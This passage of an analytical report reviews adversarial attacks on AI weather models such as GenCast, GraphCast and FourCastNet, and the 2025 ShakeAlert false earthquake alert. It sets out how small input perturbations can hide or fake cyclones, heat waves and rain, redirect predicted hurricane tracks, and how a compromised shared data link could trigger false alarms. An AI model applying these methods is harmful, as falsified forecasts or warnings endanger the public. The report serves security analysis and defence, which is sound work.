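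Imgrund and colleagues conclude that such forecasts would trigger early-warning systems in practice, but they did not connect GenCast to one. They used the same threshold worldwide, while a weather service sets its own criteria for each region. The experiment shows that the model's output can cross a threshold for extreme weather. Whether the public would then receive a warning depends on how many other sources the service consults.

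### Hiding a cyclone, a heat wave and a hurricane

The team also tried to make GenCast miss real disasters. They chose three historical disasters that it forecast correctly from unaltered input, and altered the input two and a half days before each one peaked, again within the 0.25% limit.

Cyclone Amphan struck India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. After the attack, GenCast predicted no rain in the region that the team had selected. In the intermediate forecast states, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land. A forecaster who checked these states in order would have found a coherent explanation for the dry forecast, rather than a storm that simply vanished.

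The altered forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing. The team tried to lower temperatures only in the eastern part of the heat wave, but the extreme heat also disappeared from neighbouring areas. Forecast temperatures around the North Sea dropped to between 5 and 10 °C, which is implausible during a summer heat wave. The team had set the procedure to make the temperature as low as possible, and they suggest that specifying a target temperature would avoid this.

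In an attack on GenCast's forecast of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, researchers minimised the predicted wind at the place near New Orleans where the hurricane came ashore and maximised it at another point. The predicted track shifted to the second point. The track follows the lowest air pressure, which the attack had not targeted, but GenCast changed the pressure along with the wind because the two are linked in the weather data it learned from.

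The Katrina case is probably the most dangerous of the three. Satellite images would contradict a forecast in which an existing storm vanishes, but they can't show where a storm will come ashore. Forecasters rely on models for that, and even forecasts that haven't been tampered with often disagree about landfall, as they did for Isaias.

The Japanese rerun gives some idea of how often concealment would work, which three selected events cannot show. Ueyama and colleagues tested the attack on all 219 extreme rain events of 2022 that met the threshold on land and that GenCast predicted correctly. They changed only temperature and wind in one of the two input states, and targeted the forecast 12 hours later. The attack still removed 95% of the predicted rain on average, and every grid point above the threshold for extreme rain dropped below it.

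### From the experiment to a real attack

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which operators could stop publishing. An attacker would then have to learn by trial and error, feeding false data into the real system and watching the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this kind of attack, would take 500 days, because the model runs every 12 hours and each run allows only one trial. At a centre with four runs a day, the same number would take 250 days. Both are impractical, since the weather changes between trials and every trial risks discovery. The attacker could also train a copy of the model on its published forecasts, but this would be slow too, because he cannot choose the inputs.

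An attacker may not need a copy of the target model. Ueyama and colleagues computed their changes for GenCast and fed them to GraphCast, an older Google model with a different design. The changes removed 48% of the rain in GraphCast's forecast, compared with 95% in GenCast's, and 81% of GraphCast's extreme grid points fell below the threshold. Keeping a model secret would therefore weaken the attack but not prevent it if a similar model is public. The result may overstate how well the attack transfers between models, because both of these come from Google and were trained on the same kind of data.

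It is harder to tell whether one satellite could cause the necessary changes, because the experiments started from the finished estimate of the atmosphere and not from observations. Imgrund and colleagues assign a single satellite an average share, roughly 1%, of the total observation error. Total observation error is usually larger than the background error, so they consider a limit of 0.25% of the background error cautious. But a satellite's share of the error does not determine how far its data can move the estimate against the data from all the others.

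The weighted average from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how false a reading would have to be. Suppose that 100 instruments and the short-range forecast each give a value for the same temperature, with a typical error of 1 °C. Each value then has a weight of 1/101. To shift the estimate by 0.07 °C, one instrument would have to be wrong by about 7 °C, and the quality control in the earlier example would discard its reading, because it rejects differences above 4.2 °C. A shift of 0.04 °C, which is enough for extreme heat or wind, would take an error of about 4 °C, just inside that limit. With only ten instruments, a shift of 0.07 °C would take an error of about 0.8 °C, which is smaller than the typical error and would be hard to notice.

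This picture simplifies real satellites, which carry different instruments, measure radiation instead of temperature, and pass over a given place at different times. The claim about a single satellite therefore holds only where few others observe the same thing. An attacker would also have to calculate which radiation readings produce the changes he wants after assimilation, a step the experiments left out. This would be easier with models that predict directly from observations, because he could compute the gradient with respect to the readings themselves.

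The attacker also needs the present state before the weather centre has estimated it, so he has to work from a forecast. Imgrund and colleagues propose forecasting the two states from those of a day earlier, but their published attack starts from the true states. A short-range forecast is typically wrong by one background error, which is 14 times the largest perturbation they allowed. Changes computed for one model partly worked on another, and a change computed for a slightly wrong atmosphere might also work on the real one, but they report no test of this. Computing time is not an obstacle. The rerun took 14.1 seconds per event for a single 12-hour round, so a two-day forecast might take about a minute.

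The weather centre will also replace the corrupted forecast several times before the event. Within the two days, it will produce three newer forecasts if it runs the model every 12 hours, or seven if it does so every six hours. If the attacker stops, fresh observations will gradually correct the estimate, and the disaster may vanish from the next forecast. To prevent this, he would have to keep falsifying data and recompute the changes for an ever shorter lead time. The rerun suggests that this is possible for rain, since 12 hours were enough. Imgrund and colleagues add that continuing the attack could even help him, because assimilation carries earlier errors forward and he could spread smaller changes over more time. They tested only single interventions, so it is unknown which of these two effects is stronger.

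Weather services also process a model's output before using it, for instance to correct known biases. The team thinks this is unlikely to undo the attack, because the correction starts from corrupted numbers. This argument is convincing for adjustments of a degree or two. Blending several models weakens a false forecast more, though not always enough. If one model shows an extra 221 mm of rain and an unaffected one shows none, the average is about 110 mm, still well above the 67 mm threshold for extreme rain. A false forecast that only just reached the threshold would be halved and no longer count as extreme.

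### What has happened since

Imgrund and colleagues posted a first version of their paper in April 2025 and informed the GenCast developers. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the conference in October, according to Machine Learning and Security, their research group in Berlin. The researchers had recommended delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources could be fully trusted. ECMWF was already using one by then, and NOAA soon began using one too.

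The most informative later work comes from Ueyama and colleagues, who study whether people could one day weaken real rainstorms with small interventions in the atmosphere. They used the attack as a comparison for their own method and found that it left conspicuous traces. They measured how well the pattern of extreme rain outside the target area matched the undisturbed forecast, and the attack scored between 0.47 and 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. In India and Mozambique, the rain disappeared without any increase nearby. The attack changed the input most high in the atmosphere, although heavy local rain depends mainly on the air below. They think the attack exploits flaws in the model and doesn't correspond to anything the real atmosphere would do.

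This is hard to reconcile with the plausible decline of Cyclone Amphan. The rerun allowed the attack fewer variables and much less time, and Amphan is one storm while the scores are averages over 219 events, which may explain part of the difference. If the averages are typical, a forecaster who looked beyond the target area would have a fair chance of noticing a problem.

An attacker could avoid some of these traces by using the Japanese team's method. It intervenes while GenCast is removing the noise, which keeps the result closer to weather that is likely under the model. At its strongest setting, it removed 85% of the rain, moved some of it to neighbouring areas as a real change in the weather might, and scored at least 0.957 for the pattern elsewhere. It needed smaller changes than the attack, took 8.4 seconds instead of 14.1, and worked better on GraphCast. Ueyama and colleagues did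 not design it to deceive anyone, and they have not tested whether a physics-based model would respond to the same changes. They point out that such a model needs a physically balanced starting state, and changes without this balance may quickly die away.

Other researchers have attacked additional AI weather models. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) aimed to change the forecast only within a chosen area. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) targeted the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. Arif and colleagues aimed to add weather events to forecasts, remove them or change their timing.

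## Attacks on local forecasts and cyclone tracks

When Imgrund and colleagues removed the 2006 European heat wave from GenCast's forecast, the extreme heat also disappeared from areas they had not targeted. Three other attacks allow more control over where false weather appears and what form it takes. FABLE changes the forecast for a single place, WAAPO steers a forecast towards a weather map the attacker chooses, and Cyc-Attack redirects the predicted track of a tropical cyclone. Their developers all assumed white-box access to the weather model and used only past weather data.

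### FABLE: one place at a time

An attacker who alters the forecast for one place has good reason to leave the forecast for the surrounding area unchanged. Forecasters compare each new forecast with the previous one and with other models, so every altered location gives them another chance to notice something wrong. If the forecast is right everywhere except in one city, the error looks like an ordinary miss. It is also hard to see in accuracy statistics, since an error of 10 °C at one of 1,320 grid points raises the average error by less than 0.01 °C.

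Deng and colleagues, most of them at Michigan State University, designed FABLE in May 2025 to keep both the surrounding forecast and the input data close to the originals. It separates the input into broad patterns and fine detail with a wavelet transform. In the simplest case, the transform replaces two neighbouring readings, x_1 and x_2, with

C_L = (x_1 + x_2) / √2 and C_H = (x_1 − x_2) / √2.

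C_L describes the level that the two readings share, and C_H the difference between them. If they are 20 and 22 °C, an attacker who changes only C_H can turn them into 19 and 23 °C while their average stays at 21 °C. FABLE does the same in time, latitude and longitude at once, which gives eight components. It then looks for altered components C′ that minimise

‖Y* − g(X′)‖ / √N + λ Σ ω_f ‖C_f − C′_f‖.

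Here g is the weather model, X′ is the input rebuilt from the altered components, and Y* is the attacker's target forecast, which has N values. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the target, and the second penalises changes to each component f. The penalty weight ω_f is 0.8 for detail in one dimension, 0.5 for detail in two and 0.2 for detail in all three, so changes to the finest detail are penalised least. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, changing detail disturbs the similarity between successive values no more than an equally large change to the broad patterns does. The proof assumes that broad patterns dominate the data, as they usually do in weather.

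The team attacked two models. CLCRN forecast daily temperature or rain over North America for 12 days, on a one-degree grid. FourCastNet, a global model from Nvidia, normally takes many variables as input, but the team retrained it to forecast a single variable from that variable's past values, on a grid with cells 5.6° wide. On that grid, a "local" target of nine cells is nearly 1,900 km across at the equator. The temperature targets were 9 to 10 °C above or below the original forecast.

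For North American temperature, FABLE hit its targets almost as accurately as ALA, an older attack on renewable energy forecasts, and caused 45% less error elsewhere. For global temperature, ALA did better on both measures. It missed its targets by about 0.1 °C per value and FABLE by about 0.6 °C, while both changed the forecast for the rest of the world by less than 0.02 °C. The paper's claim that FABLE consistently disturbs the surroundings less is therefore true of only three of its four data sets. FABLE did alter the input least in all four. It changed the global temperature input by an average of 0.18 °C, compared with 0.44 °C for ALA, although the limit for any single value was 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 °C.

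The results for rain were much worse. FABLE missed its targets by as much as random noise did, and the best of the other methods reduced the error by only about a tenth. Some targets were as high as the heaviest rainfall in the data and may have been out of reach. These results weaken the paper's example of an attacker who fakes heavy rain over farmland to move agricultural markets.

Deng and colleagues also ran the altered global temperature data through three standard anomaly detectors. One caught only 7% of FABLE's inputs. Another caught 95%, but about a third of its alarms were for clean data. A person looking at a map might do better than either, because the North American targets covered a single grid point, and real heat waves extend beyond a single city. The team has not tested whether inputs computed for one model also work against another. It left for future work black-box attacks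 and attacks that keep several variables physically consistent.

### WAAPO: a chosen weather map

Arif and colleagues published WAAPO in December 2025. They attacked a version of FourCastNet close to the original, with 20 variables on a quarter-degree grid of about a million points. The attacker chooses a complete weather map, and the procedure adjusts the input until the forecast resembles that map. In the experiments, the team tried to make the 24-hour forecast match conditions five days ahead. An attacker could use this to make a heat wave appear four days early.

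WAAPO can confine the changes to certain variables and to one region, and it penalises extreme values and abrupt transitions. Without the penalty on abrupt transitions, the altered data contained a plainly visible rectangular patch. In one test, the team changed only the temperature near the ground, worldwide, and the forecast moved strongly towards the target. In another, they changed it only over South America, and the forecast there changed but did not come to resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model dilutes a local change by mixing in information from neighbouring areas. They present their results as maps and report no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would work.

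They call the changes imperceptible because in total they are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. The ratio was 0.565 for the worldwide attack and 0.105 for South America. However, the noise in this comparison affects all 20 variables at every grid point, and the attack concentrates its changes in one variable. With noise of 0.3 standard deviations, the typical change to a temperature value in the worldwide attack comes to

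0.3 × 0.565 × √20 ≈ 0.76

standard deviations. The South American attack also used only 6% of the grid points, which gives about 0.6. The standard deviation of global temperature in Deng and colleagues' data is 21 °C, so if FourCastNet uses a similar scale, typical values were wrong by about 16 °C in one attack and 12 °C in the other. Changes of that size would be conspicuous to any weather service.

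The team also sees an advantage in leaving wind and pressure unchanged. A meteorologist could see this as a warning sign, since a large mass of air can't warm by that much without affecting the pressure. The team lists shifting a hurricane as a possible use, but that would require attacks on pressure, which they leave to later work.

### Cyc-Attack: a different track for the storm

An AI weather model predicts pressure, wind and temperature, and a separate program, the tracker, locates any cyclone in the finished forecast. Google's developers used a tracker based on ECMWF's published protocols in *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced their model. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* presents an attack on this combination of model and tracker. The paper, first released in October 2025 and since revised, shares its first author with the FABLE paper. In one of its examples,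 the attacker diverts the forecast track of Hurricane Maria towards a region with many oil refineries to profit from the reaction in the energy market.

The team used GraphCast on a one-degree grid with TempestExtremes, an open-source tracker. TempestExtremes searches for points of low pressure beneath a core of warm air and links them from one time step to the next. It accepts a chain as a cyclone only if the chain lasts at least 54 hours and has winds of 10 m/s or more for at least ten time steps. These rules give an attacker no gradient to follow, because deepening a low slightly changes nothing until it crosses a threshold. The team therefore treated the tracker as a black box and trained a neural network to imitate it.

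Cyclones occupy fewer than one in 10,000 grid points, which made it difficult for the network to imitate the tracker. When trained on exact positions, the network marked about 430 false cyclone points on each world map. When the team gave it partial credit for points close to a real cyclone, that number fell to about 13, but the share of the tracker's detections it missed rose from 1% to 19%.

An intruder inside a forecasting centre could use Cyc-Attack to edit the finished forecast before the tracker reads it. For three-day forecasts, the tracker then followed 56% of the false tracks, compared with 32% for ALA. For nine-and-a-half-day forecasts of ten major storms, the figures were 75% and 22%. A false track counted as followed if the tracker's output stayed close to it for at least half of its points.

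An attacker who controls only the model's input has a harder task, because he can alter only two moments in time but has to influence 38 forecast steps. Cyc-Attack first computes the altered forecast the attacker wants, then looks for an input that leads GraphCast to produce something similar, and finally refines that input. This succeeded for 65% of the tracks in the ten-storm test, compared with 4% for ALA. About a quarter of the tracks that TempestExtremes found after the attack matched no target, so the forecast also contained storms the attacker did not intend. Each attack took about nine minutes on a single graphics processor.

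The team capped each change at three standard deviations, and the average change was about 0.05. They consider the altered values largely realistic, though they note that those for geopotential, which gives the height of a pressure level, "slightly exceed" the range in their data. But the highest altered value puts the 500 hPa level at about 6,460 metres, some 430 metres above anything in the records of 285 cyclones. At 300 hPa the excess is about 770 metres. A simple check for impossible values would catch this, even though a standard anomaly detector flagged only three of the ten altered inputs. The team suggests a tighter cap, but this would also reduce how far the attack can move a storm in the forecast.

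Distance is the main limit that the team reports. They tested it on Hurricane Zeta of 2020, with false tracks at different average distances from the original one:

| Average distance | Target grid points hit | Counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 755 km | none | no |
| 480 km | 40% | no |
| 240 km | 40% | yes |
| 180 km | 50% | yes |

At 755 km, the original track disappeared from the forecast, but no storm appeared on the false track. The two successes are less convincing than they look because, for these long forecasts, the team counted a point as a match if it lay within 2°, or about 220 km. A track that the attack had not moved at all might therefore have counted as a match for the nearest target.

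When the team tried to remove Zeta's track altogether, the attack succeeded, so hiding a storm may be easier than moving it elsewhere. Moving a storm a short distance could still do harm, though. Isaias came ashore at Destin instead of near Mobile Bay, a difference of only about 150 km.

### Blurred storms and real extremes

Marco Froelich and Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva tried similar attacks on a more detailed, quarter-degree version of GraphCast. They wanted to create artificial cyclones for research, not to deceive a weather service. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026), an abstract for the European Geosciences Union's meeting in May, reports that standard attacks could control where a cyclone went but blurred it, so that temperature, wind and the height of pressure levels changed less sharply across the storm than they do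 in reality. The abstract gives no figures for either effect.

AI weather models tend to blur storms anyway, because training that minimises squared error rewards vague forecasts. Suppose that a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to appear at A or B. A model that predicts it at A has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong (1 for the false storm and 1 for the missed one), so its average error is 1. If it predicts a storm of strength 0.5 at both places, the squared error is always 0.5. Froelich and Engelke repeated their attacks on a version of GraphCast that other researchers had retrained to preserve fine detail, and the storms still came out blurred. A false storm would probably be easier to spot against that model's normally sharper forecasts.

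Blurring also limits what Cyc-Attack's published success rates mean for warnings. The tracker accepts winds of 10 m/s, less than a third of the minimum for a hurricane. An attack can count as successful without the false storm reaching hurricane strength, so it might shift a track without producing winds that warrant a hurricane warning.

Other researchers have used the same kind of search to find starting conditions from which a model develops a more severe event. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) made the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest nearly 3.7 °C more intense in NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with machine learning. In *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), a small change to the starting conditions produced a storm like Hurricane Sandy. An attacker might prefer such conditions because a storm that follows from real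 atmospheric processes could also appear in a physics-based model that starts from the same data, in which case comparing the two models would not reveal the attack. Neither study was designed to fool a forecaster, and neither limited its changes to ones that could pass a weather centre's checks.

### Comparing the attacks

| Attack | System attacked | Size of the change | Result | Limit reported by the developers |
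|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | CLCRN and a simplified FourCastNet | up to 2.5 standard deviations per value; 0.18 °C on average for global temperature | global temperature within about 0.6 °C of the target; rain no better than random noise | one variable at a time; no black-box test |
| WAAPO | FourCastNet | 0.105 to 0.565 of the total size of random noise | maps only, no success rate | regional forecast did not match the target |
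| Cyc-Attack on the forecast | TempestExtremes, reading GraphCast's output | under 0.001 on average | 56% of false tracks over 3 days, 75% over 9.5 days | GraphCast may be unable to produce the edited forecast |
| Cyc-Attack on the input | GraphCast and TempestExtremes | up to 3 standard deviations per value; 0.05 on average | 65% of false tracks over 9.5 days | weakens as the false track moves further away |
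| Froelich and Engelke | detailed GraphCast | not given | control of the track, no figures | storms too blurred |

The sizes of these changes are not comparable with those in the GenCast attack. Imgrund and colleagues measured changes relative to the background error, which is typically around 1 °C for temperature, while the standard deviations here describe how much the weather varies around the world. A change of 0.05 here can therefore be larger than a change of 0.07 in the GenCast attack.

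### What would carry over to a weather service

Editing the finished forecast is the attack that carries over most directly to operational forecasting, because it happens after data assimilation and so avoids every check on the observations. However, the attacker needs access to the centre's forecast files, and could then probably alter other products too. Operational models are likely to be sensitive to attack as well, since the attacks worked on several model designs, including a quarter-degree version of GraphCast. None of these studies attacked AIFS, the model that ECMWF runs every day.

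It is far less certain that an attacker could produce the required input through false observations. All the attacks on model input, like the one on GenCast, began with a finished estimate of the atmosphere. FABLE's preference for fine detail could be a serious handicap at this step. Suppose that two neighbouring points have one instrument each, and that the errors of the short-range forecast at the two points have a correlation of ρ. If an attacker adds the same error to both readings, the share that reaches the estimate is

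σ_b² (1 + ρ) / (σ_b² (1 + ρ) + σ_o²).

If he raises one reading and lowers the other by the same amount, the share is

σ_b² (1 − ρ) / (σ_b² (1 − ρ) + σ_o²).

With equal forecast and instrument errors and a correlation of 0.9, assimilation keeps 66% of the shared error but only 9% of the opposing errors. It therefore suppresses the kind of change FABLE tends to make, and the attacker would have to falsify the readings by 11 times the change he wants. WAAPO changes only temperature, but assimilation systems link temperature to wind and pressure and would adjust those as well. Cyc-Attack's changes to pressure are smoother and might survive better, but nobody has tested how well any of these attacks survive assimilation.

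The few experiments with falsified observations suggest that crude changes have little effect on forecasts. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) examines a scheme that would pay station owners according to how much their data contribute to a forecast. In simulations, some owners altered their readings by 10 to 50% to earn more. The effect on the forecasts was negligible on average, although in rare cases five owners acting together raised one model's error by up to 38%. The experiment doesn't show how much five owners could alter a forecast with readings chosen for that purpose.

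Models that predict directly from observations would change this assessment, because they replace assimilation with a learned step. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), randomly withholding half of the weather stations from such a model reduced its accuracy only modestly over 18 hours. Unlike missing readings, however, false ones can push the forecast in a chosen direction. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) points out that earlier models of this kind did not estimate their uncertainty, so forecasters had no spread of outcomes to show when a prediction was fragile. It is unknown whether the learned step would dampen opposing errors as assimilation does.

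## False detections in earthquake early warning

Earthquake warning systems guard against false readings mainly by requiring several stations to agree. On 4 December 2025 this protection failed, and ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that did not happen. Five of the well over a thousand stations it uses had sent misleading data. Technical faults and local noise caused the errors, not an attack, but the episode shows that false data from a few stations can trigger a false alarm.

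### From the first wave to the phone

ShakeAlert's seismic stations continuously send readings to four processing centres in California and Washington state. Software there compares each signal's average strength over a short, recent period with its average over a longer one. When the ratio between them jumps, the station "triggers". An arriving P-wave can cause this, but so can nearby traffic, a faulty instrument or a large earthquake on another continent.

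An algorithm called EPIC almost always makes the first detection in ShakeAlert. *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that went live in March 2024, in which EPIC needs triggers from at least four stations. According to *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024), one second of data from one station and half a second from each of three others can be enough. An alert to millions of people may therefore be based on a total of two and a half seconds of recordings.

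EPIC uses the arrival times to work out where and when the earthquake began. Latitude, longitude and starting time are three unknowns, so some location and starting time will usually fit any three arrival times, even if the signals had unrelated causes. A fourth station is needed to check whether the signals are consistent with a single earthquake. If the software also had to work out the depth, it would need a fifth.

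The magnitude depends on how strongly the ground moved and how far away the earthquake was. EPIC uses a formula fitted to past earthquakes. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Generalized Neural Networks for Real-Time Earthquake Early Warning*, use a similar one:

M = log₁₀(A) + 1.11 log₁₀(r/100) + 0.00189 (r − 100) + 3.0

Here A is the recorded amplitude and r is the distance in kilometres. If the recorded amplitude is ten times too large, the station's magnitude estimate is one unit too high. If the software places the earthquake 100 km from the station instead of 50 km, the same signal yields a magnitude 0.43 higher.

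Averaging over several stations reduces such errors, but EPIC gives more weight to the stations with the longest recordings, so one or two of the first four can dominate the average. If one station has half the total weight, a tenfold error in its signal raises the combined magnitude by 0.5, compared with 0.25 if all four count equally. ShakeAlert's developers introduced this weighting because the older version underestimated the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes. They accepted more sensitivity to a single unusual station in exchange for speed in large earthquakes.

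Two other algorithms refine the result. FinDer compares the pattern of the strongest shaking with precomputed patterns, and GFAST-PGD uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. GFAST-PGD has its own data links, so it could provide a useful independent check, but it contributes only if the combined magnitude has reached 6.0 and its own estimate is at least 7.0. It can therefore raise the estimated magnitude of a great earthquake but cannot help correct a false detection below magnitude 6.0.

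The software then predicts the shaking in each area and publishes a message if the magnitude and location meet set criteria. Where stations are dense, this usually happens four to six seconds after the earthquake begins. Many phones on a fast internet connection receive the alert less than a second later, and the MyShake app takes two to five seconds. In a 2019 test, wireless emergency alerts took between four seconds and tens of seconds. Some operators also use the messages to slow trains automatically.

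ShakeAlert restricts alerts to a radius of 100 km for the first five seconds because early magnitude estimates tend to be too high. When an earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first estimate was 6.4, but it had fallen to 5.5 by the end of the five seconds, so Sacramento did not receive an unnecessary emergency alert. The restriction works because the waves of a real earthquake keep reaching new stations, whose data correct the estimate, but it does not help if the estimate stays wrong.

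### Where ShakeAlert uses machine learning

ShakeAlert's three main algorithms rely on formulas, templates and fixed rules. The Southern California Seismic Network's *Overview of ShakeAlert EEW Algorithms and EEW Operations at Caltech* describes each algorithm as of March 2025 and presents none as machine learning. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026), a US Geological Survey paper, lists the same three for the system as it ran in December 2024.

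The closest machine learning has come to public alerts is mEPIC, a separate version of EPIC that Lux and colleagues have run on live data since April 2023. It contains a neural network meant to reject false triggers. Elsewhere at USGS, the National Earthquake Information Center uses deep learning to refine arrival times found by conventional software, according to *Which picker fits my data?* (2021). The center catalogues earthquakes and does not issue ShakeAlert's warnings. On this evidence, conventional software rather than a learned model produced the false alarm in Nevada.

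### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

At 8:07 a.m., ShakeAlert placed the earthquake 23 km east of Carson City and estimated its magnitude at 5.9, an estimate that never changed. It predicted moderate shaking in Carson City within about seven seconds, light shaking in Reno and South Lake Tahoe a few seconds later, and weak shaking in Sacramento, 186 km away.

Phones buzzed as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles from the supposed epicentre, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. S-waves take about 80 seconds to travel that far, so people there had to wait more than a minute before they could infer anything from the lack of shaking. Even in Sacramento, the predicted shaking was too weak for wireless emergency alerts, so most Bay Area alerts probably came through channels with a lower threshold, such as MyShake.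 Four million Californians had downloaded that app, according to KQED. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California* reported that it was unclear how many phones had received an alert.

Nobody approved the false alert about a Nevada earthquake before it went out. "Nobody dropped the ball," ShakeAlert's operations lead said (The Washington Times, 2025). A USGS geophysicist quoted by KSL recalled that the seismologist on duty had immediately corrected exaggerated magnitudes in the past, but such corrections come after the alert. USGS deleted the Nevada earthquake from its website within moments, but phones had already sounded the alarm.

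The explanation changed during the investigation. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reported preliminary findings that a faulty power system at one Nevada station had played a role. Angie Lux, who leads the work on mEPIC, said that the malfunctioning station had disrupted data transmission and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data.

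USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, published on 13 January 2026, gave a fuller account. Three of the five stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a town or city, picked up local noise. The account does not mention the power system. A power failure could have caused the communications fault, which would reconcile the two versions, but USGS has not confirmed this.

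The four-station rule worked as written, since five stations had triggered. The checks that should have rejected their signals failed. USGS acknowledges that its software has safeguards against such signals and that they "proved insufficient", but it does not name them. Five members of Congress had asked in a December letter why several stations would report shaking when there was none and what safeguards existed (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025).

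The location probably made the error more likely. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the same part of Nevada in December 2024, ShakeAlert took 16.3 seconds to issue its first message, about three times as long as in densely monitored areas. Where stations are sparse, real waves take longer to reach four of them, and there are fewer working stations nearby whose data could contradict a false trigger. Zhang and Zhang note that some warning systems also require a certain share of the stations in an area to trigger, such as 40%. Five false triggers could satisfy a 40% rule only if the area had no more than 12 stations.

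After the false alarm, ShakeAlert's operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations. In January, USGS said it was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, but gave no date for completing them. The changes must not slow down real alerts. According to *Earthquake Early Warning Testing* (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026), USGS tests each proposed change on a separate platform, where the change should improve warning time or accuracy without adding much complexity.

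Events since then give only a rough idea of how well the system is working. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reported that in March 2026, USGS's website listed several earthquakes in northern California that had not happened, with magnitudes between 3.2 and 3.8. They were too small to set off phones. It is unclear whether they came from the same software, so they do not prove that the December problem persists. In April, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Lyon County, Nevada, triggered a ShakeAlert notification, according to ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026), so the precautions had not stopped the system from detecting earthquakes there. University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) announced that USGS and the Nevada Seismological Laboratory are planning to bring ShakeAlert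 to Nevada. This would require more stations in the state, which should make false triggers easier to rule out.

ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 alerts since 2019, and this was the first for an earthquake that did not happen. That is a false alarm ratio of about 0.6%, not counting alerts for real earthquakes whose magnitude the system overestimated. At roughly 28 alerts a year, one deliberate false alarm a year would raise the ratio to about 3.5%.

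### What agreement between stations is worth

Five stations that agree seem to be strong evidence, but that depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger in any given half-minute. If the five triggers are unrelated, the chance that all of them occur together is

(10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵.

On 4 December there were only three separate causes. If each of these also has a chance of 1 in 1,000, the result is

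(10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹,

which is a million times more likely.

The assumed rate for a single station is plausible. For a study discussed below, researchers collected 946,000 false triggers from southern California over about two and a half years, or roughly 1,000 a day. Spread over some 350 stations, that would be about three a day at each station, or close to a 1 in 1,000 chance in any half-minute. The figure for a communications fault is only a guess, and such faults are probably much rarer.

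A year has about a million half-minutes, so for one group of five stations, the coincidence would happen about once in a billion years with five separate causes and about once in 1,000 years with three. A network of 1,700 stations could be divided into 340 such groups, so the coincidence would happen somewhere in the network every three million years with five causes and every three years with three. ShakeAlert's record of one false alarm in six years is much closer to the second figure. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores all the other checks, but it shows that assuming independence can make false alarms seem far rarer than they are.

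Two causes could have met the rule instead of three. The communications fault supplied three of the four stations required, and either the broken seismometer or the local noise could have supplied the fourth, provided that the software accepted the resulting location and magnitude. Two independent causes with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each have a 1 in a million chance of coinciding.

A communications fault may keep producing false triggers for an hour. If a given neighbouring station has a 0.1% chance of triggering by accident in each half-minute, the chance that it does so at least once in that hour is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or 11%. Finding and disconnecting a faulty link quickly therefore matters as much as preventing the fault.

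An attacker who controls a link shared by four or more stations can make them all trigger together, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence of an earthquake. The attacker would still have to send signals that the software accepts as an earthquake, but the faults in Nevada produced such signals by accident. Breaking into poorly protected instruments one at a time would take more work for the same result. How hard a network is to deceive therefore depends more on how many separate routes its data travel than on how many stations it has.

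### Teaching software to recognise noise

Each station could also produce fewer false triggers. In *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning*, Meier, Ross and colleagues (2019) trained five kinds of classifier to distinguish local earthquakes from other abrupt signals, using 374,000 recordings of earthquakes in Japan and southern California and the 946,000 false triggers mentioned above. At the time, ShakeAlert's software still falsely detected earthquakes several times a year despite the four-station rule, though ShakeAlert was not yet sending public alerts.

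The best two classifiers needed three seconds of data after the onset. They recognised 99.3% of the earthquake recordings, and 99.5% of the signals they labelled as earthquakes were earthquakes. The test data contained equal numbers of earthquakes and noise signals, so the classifiers mistook about five in every 1,000 noise signals for earthquakes. At 1,000 false triggers a day, they would make about five such mistakes. An older ShakeAlert algorithm had treated 184 a day as possible earthquakes. The new classifiers might make fewer than five mistakes a day in practice, because Meier and colleagues had discarded about 600,000 of the easiest noise recordings.

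These results are seven years old and come from stored recordings. Most of the errors involved distant earthquakes or mislabelled recordings. The noise included some instrument malfunctions, but a new kind of communications fault could look different from anything in the training data. mEPIC uses one of these classifiers on live data, which is a better test, but the 2024 abstract by Lux and colleagues gives no error rates. It is therefore unknown whether mEPIC would have rejected the signals from Nevada.

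A reliable classifier could also tempt developers to relax the four-station rule. *An EPIC Machine Learning Implementation*, an earlier abstract on the same project, names detection with fewer stations as something to explore. This would give people close to the epicentre more time. It would also be safe enough against random noise. If only 0.5% of false triggers get through, the chance for one station falls from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and three stations with a classifier would be wrong together 8,000 times less often than four without one:

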